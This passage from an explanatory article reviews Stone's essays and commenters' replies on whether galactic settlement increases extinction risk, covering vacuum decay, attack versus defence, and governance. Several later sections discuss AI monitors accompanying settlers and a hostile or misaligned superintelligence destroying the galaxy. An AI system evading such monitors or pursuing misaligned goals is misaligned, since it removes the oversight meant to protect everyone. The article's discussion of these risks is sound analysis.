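His case for Mars in particular is weaker. In the interstellar essay, he doubts that even launching the first interstellar mission would be irreversible, because later, faster ships could probably catch up with it. People on Earth should find it much easier to influence a planet they can reach in months. Stone agreed with a commenter that any point of no return seemed to depend on the circumstances. Still, the idea raises a problem for supporters of settlement, because Mars becomes a real backup only when it can survive without Earth, and at that point Earth also loses its simplest means of control, the power to withhold supplies.

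### The older argument from space wars

Deudney and the philosopher Phil (Émile) Torres had already argued that settling space could make extinction more likely, mainly because of war. Torres expects colonists to evolve into different species with terrible weapons, and credits Deudney's book *Dark Skies* as the inspiration in Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*. As *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the argument, the colonies would be too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that distance gives defenders an overwhelming advantage, and that nobody would travel so far for plunder while billions of stars lay undefended.

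Stone's argument doesn't depend on war, because one accident would be enough, and Ord considered it more robust for that reason. Ćirković's reply applies to part of it. He calls galaxy-destroying weapons unreasonable speculation, because tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. But vacuum decay would spread without anyone supplying that energy. Ćirković dismisses it on other grounds, saying that nobody knows whether the vacuum is metastable and that a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural one. He takes that to be an extinction-level asteroid impact, at about one in a hundred million per year, or one in a million per century, the same as Ord's q. Each of a million planets could pass this test by running slightly less than that risk, but together they would have about a 63%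 chance per century of destroying everyone.

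## Could a civilisation spread across the galaxy prevent these disasters?

In June 2025 Stone made two guesses about each of ten dangers: the chance that it could happen at all, and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it did. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the danger is a real galactic x-risk. Six of the ten are:

| Danger | Could it happen? | Would it end a galactic civilisation? | Both |
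|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The other four come from speculative physics and include time travel and collisions with other universes. Stone gave each a 10% chance of being possible, but said a conservative figure would be closer to 1%. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one is a real galactic x-risk is 31% using the 10% figure and about 3.5% using the 1% figure.

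These guesses fit Stone's confidence in the list as a whole. If superintelligence, self-replicating machines and vacuum decay were independent, the guesses for those three alone would imply a 97.5% chance that at least one is a real threat. But Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the comments that some entries overlap. For instance, a superintelligence or an alien fleet might destroy the galaxy by triggering vacuum decay, which already has its own row.

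Readers received the essay warmly, though many disagreed with the claim in its title. Toby Tremlett, who curated it on the EA Forum, called it underrated and set up the poll on that claim. Four readers who explained their votes put their disagreement at 50% to 70%, though people with objections may have been more likely to comment. The essay scored 144 on the EA Forum, and the LessWrong version scored 27.

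One of the four, who writes as Sharmake, thought most of the listed disasters either could be defended against or required "shaky premises about physics". In Sharmake's view, a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm, a cloud of structures collecting a star's energy, would be almost impossible to wipe out unless physicists are badly wrong about something. Sharmake suggested that a better title would refer to the "unacknowledged tail risks" of interstellar travel, meaning unlikely but extreme ones.

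### Could anyone trigger vacuum decay?

Finnveden objected to the 50% figure for vacuum decay. It is close to the average answer in the physicists' survey, but the physicists were asked whether decay is possible, not whether anyone could cause it. Stone replied that the 50% was his own estimate, and that he thought sufficiently advanced technology could cause decay if it is possible. Finnveden answered with the example of the impossibly heavy black hole, and also said that physicists might be able to describe a lower-energy vacuum even if there is no way to move the universe into it.

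Natural vacuum decay would be no more likely if people lived around a million stars than around one, so only decay that somebody can trigger supports Stone's argument against expansion.

The survey can't establish how likely that is. Stone and colleagues identified 105 suitable researchers but received only 20 responses. They also suspect that worry about public alarm over particle colliders led some respondents, probably unconsciously, to give low answers.

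*Destroying the universe* offers more specific reasons for doubt. The best-understood way to start a bubble of the new vacuum would take less than a kilojoule of energy, about a quarter of a food calorie. But somebody would have to create many Higgs particles together as a single wave converging on a tiny region, and ordinary collisions would produce debris that ruined the wave. A tiny black hole is another possible trigger, but making one with existing methods might require an accelerator almost as long as the Milky Way's radius, and physicists disagree about whether the black hole would cause decay.

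More than half of that essay's 25% estimate comes from a separate guess about quantum gravity, for which physicists have no complete theory. So there is a good case that the known methods would fail, but a much weaker one that unknown methods would.

### Attack and defence

In 2025, Stone accepted that wars have usually favoured the defender, but he expected attackers to win at the limits of technology. People built countries over thousands of years, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He thought that, at those limits, a benevolent superintelligence couldn't protect the galaxy from a hostile one built elsewhere, especially if the hostile one didn't care about its own survival. He also couldn't imagine a defence against a probe that studied its target's defences and redesigned itself to beat them. He admitted that most people he had talked to disagreed, and invited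 readers to change his mind.

Most of the objections were about distance. Nuclear missiles can reach cities in minutes, and cities can't move. In a comment on Rendall's 2024 post, Arepo argued that an attacker who brings a laser into the target's star system gives defenders plenty of time to see it coming. An attacker who fires from much further away needs more power and a bigger lens, which is easier to spot and attack during construction. Arepo cited an estimate that lasers are effective only within about one light second against anything that can react. That is less than the distance from Earth to the Moon, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than 130 million light seconds away.

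Finnveden added that a target can move unpredictably. An attacker aiming at a space habitat ten light years away sees where it was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. If the habitat has changed its speed by one metre per second in that time, it could be about 600,000 km from where the attacker expected. A planet can't dodge like this, so the argument works better for habitats. Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that attackers would have the advantage, but stressed that this was only one argument.

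Self-replicating probes are harder to dismiss, because they can correct their course on the way to the target. Finnveden thought an advanced civilisation could watch for the weapons the probes built and destroy them in time. He also noted that the scenario Stone had borrowed from Charlie Stross involves probes that kill young civilisations before they develop advanced technology. Arepo saw no reason why self-replicating robots built as weapons should have an advantage over robots built for peaceful purposes. If defenders are already in place with similar machines, an attacker gains no obvious advantage from being able to make copies.

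By February 2026 Stone had changed his mind. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, he writes that fundamental physics probably favours defence in space, though nobody knows by how much. He suggests that settlers could surround their star systems with debris to destroy anything approaching at close to the speed of light. He still worries about probes released in uninhabited space, where they could grow in power before anyone noticed.

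This change removes much of the support for the two highest figures in his table. It may help explain why he now puts the chance that galactic x-risks are real at only 20% to 70%. Vacuum decay remains a concern, because a debris field wouldn't stop it and nobody would see it coming in time to respond. Stone's current worries also include faster-than-light travel, which might allow undetectable attacks, and "memetic hazards", ideas contagious and harmful enough to topple civilisations.

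### Outrunning a disaster

Even if settlers couldn't stop vacuum decay, some might escape it. Jelle Donders suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so no disaster could reach them all. Dan_Keys pointed out that speeds don't simply add up in special relativity. Two probes that each leave home at 0.7 times the speed of light separate at about 0.94 times the speed of light, not 1.4, so a signal or disaster from one can still reach the other. The expansion of the universe would eventually put them out of each other's reach, but only after about 20 billion years, according to an AI model that Keys consulted.

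Donders then pictured the survivors as a thin shell of settlements moving outwards while the disaster destroyed everything behind them. *Destroying the universe* includes a model of this. If settlers expand almost as fast as the bubbles, some of the outermost galaxies survive. If they expand more slowly, or if galaxies trigger decay soon after people arrive, the bubbles catch nearly everyone. Running away could therefore prevent total extinction but would save only a fraction of the civilisation.

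### Six requirements and a ban

Since some disasters may be impossible to survive, Stone's essay turns to preventing anyone from starting them. He sets six requirements for a system of government that could do this:

1. It must spread ahead of humanity, or at least alongside it.
2. Nobody must be able to overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
3. It must know every route to a galactic disaster or to astronomical suffering.
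4. It must be able to observe any activity that could lead to either.
5. It must have the power to stop anyone who tries.
6. It must find emerging alien civilisations and either absorb them into the system or work with them.

Stone says the third, fourth and fifth "basically describe God", and concludes that people might need to build a superintelligence before they settle other stars. He proposes banning interstellar travel until humanity has dealt with the dangers and worked out how to govern a galaxy.

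A ban might have few drawbacks for a long time. Stone cites a median forecast of 2248, from the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first interstellar mission with people aboard. While humanity remains in one solar system, governments could also watch for launches much more easily than they could later watch millions of distant colonies. But the condition for lifting the ban is very strict, because the third requirement is to know every route to disaster, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure they had done so.

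Stone recognises that his system sounds authoritarian. A system that nobody can overthrow also cannot be corrected by force if its builders gave it bad values. In a later reply to a commenter, he suggested that a central authority could send out updates at the speed of light. A correction would still take 50,000 years to reach a colony 50,000 light years away, and whoever controlled the centre would control the galaxy. In his essay, Stone also raises the possibility of a "back door" that would permit a galactic disaster if the system failed to prevent astronomical suffering. This fits his view that endless suffering would be worse than extinction, but the system meant to protect everyone would then contain a means of destroying them.

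A reader on LessWrong thought much of this was moot because humanity would almost certainly create a superintelligence before it built an interstellar civilisation, and the superintelligence would control what people could do with matter in every settled region. Finnveden likewise expected very capable AI to arrive with plenty of time to find solutions, provided people had solved alignment. Stone replied to the LessWrong reader that the important moment comes earlier, when expansion becomes inevitable. That could be the first mission, which might leave before a superintelligence exists. He told Finnveden he feared a period in which AI sped up technology more than it improved human wisdom.

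### Safeguards with less power

Several commenters looked for a less drastic solution than an all-powerful government. Buck expected people to find a way to enforce laws, such as sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them doing anything too dangerous.

If every settlement carries the same monitor, their safety depends mostly on whether that one design works, rather than on the good sense of each separate government. Toby Ord made the related point that the chance of disaster from each settlement would have to be extraordinarily small, but people wouldn't need to be equally confident that they had made it so small. A design could be almost perfectly safe even if its makers were only 99% sure of that. If they were wrong, though, every settlement would have the same flaw.

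Ord would prefer that almost no settlement could cause a galactic disaster. Some settlements might have no people and only gather energy. In others, people might live happily with simple technology, or inside virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect the outside world. He had long thought that all settlements should share a constitution forbidding them to attack each other or prepare advanced weapons, but this wouldn't prevent accidents.

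Jacob Watts proposed monitors with a much narrower job. They would look only for signs that somebody was building something like a vacuum decay device, delete all other data immediately, and alert others rather than use force themselves. Stone liked the idea but asked whether help could arrive before the culprit acted. If the nearest help is ten light years away, the alert takes ten years to reach it and the response takes at least another ten. Watts conceded that the monitors might need considerable power of their own, which would make privacy harder to protect.

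In his 2026 sequel, Stone is more optimistic about Watts's plan, because monitors might notice suspicious activity long before anyone began building the device. Monitoring would work well if the device had to be an accelerator the size of a galaxy, but badly if it could be small.

Aviel Parrack thought strong government would be necessary even if defenders always won. If one star system tortured its inhabitants, the defenders' advantage would protect the torturers from everyone who wanted to stop them. Others could intervene if attackers had the advantage, but then they could also destroy each other. Defence dominance therefore makes extinction less likely but some s-risks harder to end. Parrack thought humanity could do without strong government only if good societies naturally outcompeted bad ones, which seemed unlikely.

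Parrack proposed giving final enforcement power to AI systems that could do very little except prevent catastrophe and tyranny, leaving people free in most other ways. Stone broadly agreed, but noted that the result would depend on what the designers thought was good. For example, designers who valued spreading all life might fill the universe with suffering wild animals.

### Powerful, divergent and abundant

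In his sequel, Stone argues that a galactic disaster becomes inevitable when there are actors that are powerful enough to cause one, divergent enough to make independent choices, and abundant, meaning spread across many places. An actor could be a civilisation, an AI or anything else with goals. Removing any one of these features would reduce the danger, so he looks for ways to do that without wasting the galaxy's resources, creating suffering or taking away people's freedom.

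A central enforcer could limit power by stopping every other civilisation from owning enough resources to start a galactic disaster. This might work if vacuum decay takes the energy of a hundred stars, but it would not protect against a harmful idea, or against somebody who found a way to produce the sub-kilojoule trigger with few resources. Stone worries that the enforcer could become corrupt or cause a disaster itself, and that its control over borders and communications would conflict with free will. Civilisations could police one another instead, but with billions of them, a few would probably ignore the limit and pool their resources.

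Stone thinks divergence is probably the easiest of the three features to remove. He proposes making every settlement behave predictably, perhaps by putting similar AI systems in charge and updating them from one central place. But an error or a successful attack at the centre could then affect the whole civilisation.

Finally, humanity could send machines to gather resources from other stars without founding independent societies there. People might then flourish in virtual worlds nearer home. Stone sees few practical obstacles if digital minds can have experiences, but anyone who thinks they can't would see the plan as a terrible waste. Aliens would also undermine the plan, because humanity couldn't keep the number of powerful civilisations low if others already existed. Stone admits that in this case a cautious humanity might have no say in how the galaxy is run, which would be a reason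 to expand quickly.

People may not need to impose any of this if advanced civilisations come to agree on their own. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Stone expects that if it is correct, and civilisations tend to discover the same truths, few will risk destroying everything. He considers this one of the best reasons to be less alarmed. Civilisations would only have to agree to avoid experiments and weapons that could end the galaxy.

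Civilisations would have to agree very widely to prevent these disasters. If 99.9999% of 100 billion star systems agreed, 100,000 would still be outside the agreement. Even shared values might not prevent a disaster, since civilisations that agreed on the importance of ending suffering might also agree to cause a galactic disaster to end it.

Stone does not favour any of these plans. He says any plan made now is "extremely likely to be very bad", and that a superintelligence will replace it with a better one if people solve alignment. He therefore considers AI alignment the most tractable work on the problem today, along with general efforts to put humanity in a good position to decide its future. Most of the safeguards above also depend on alignment, since a misaligned monitor sent to every star would itself be a galactic x-risk.
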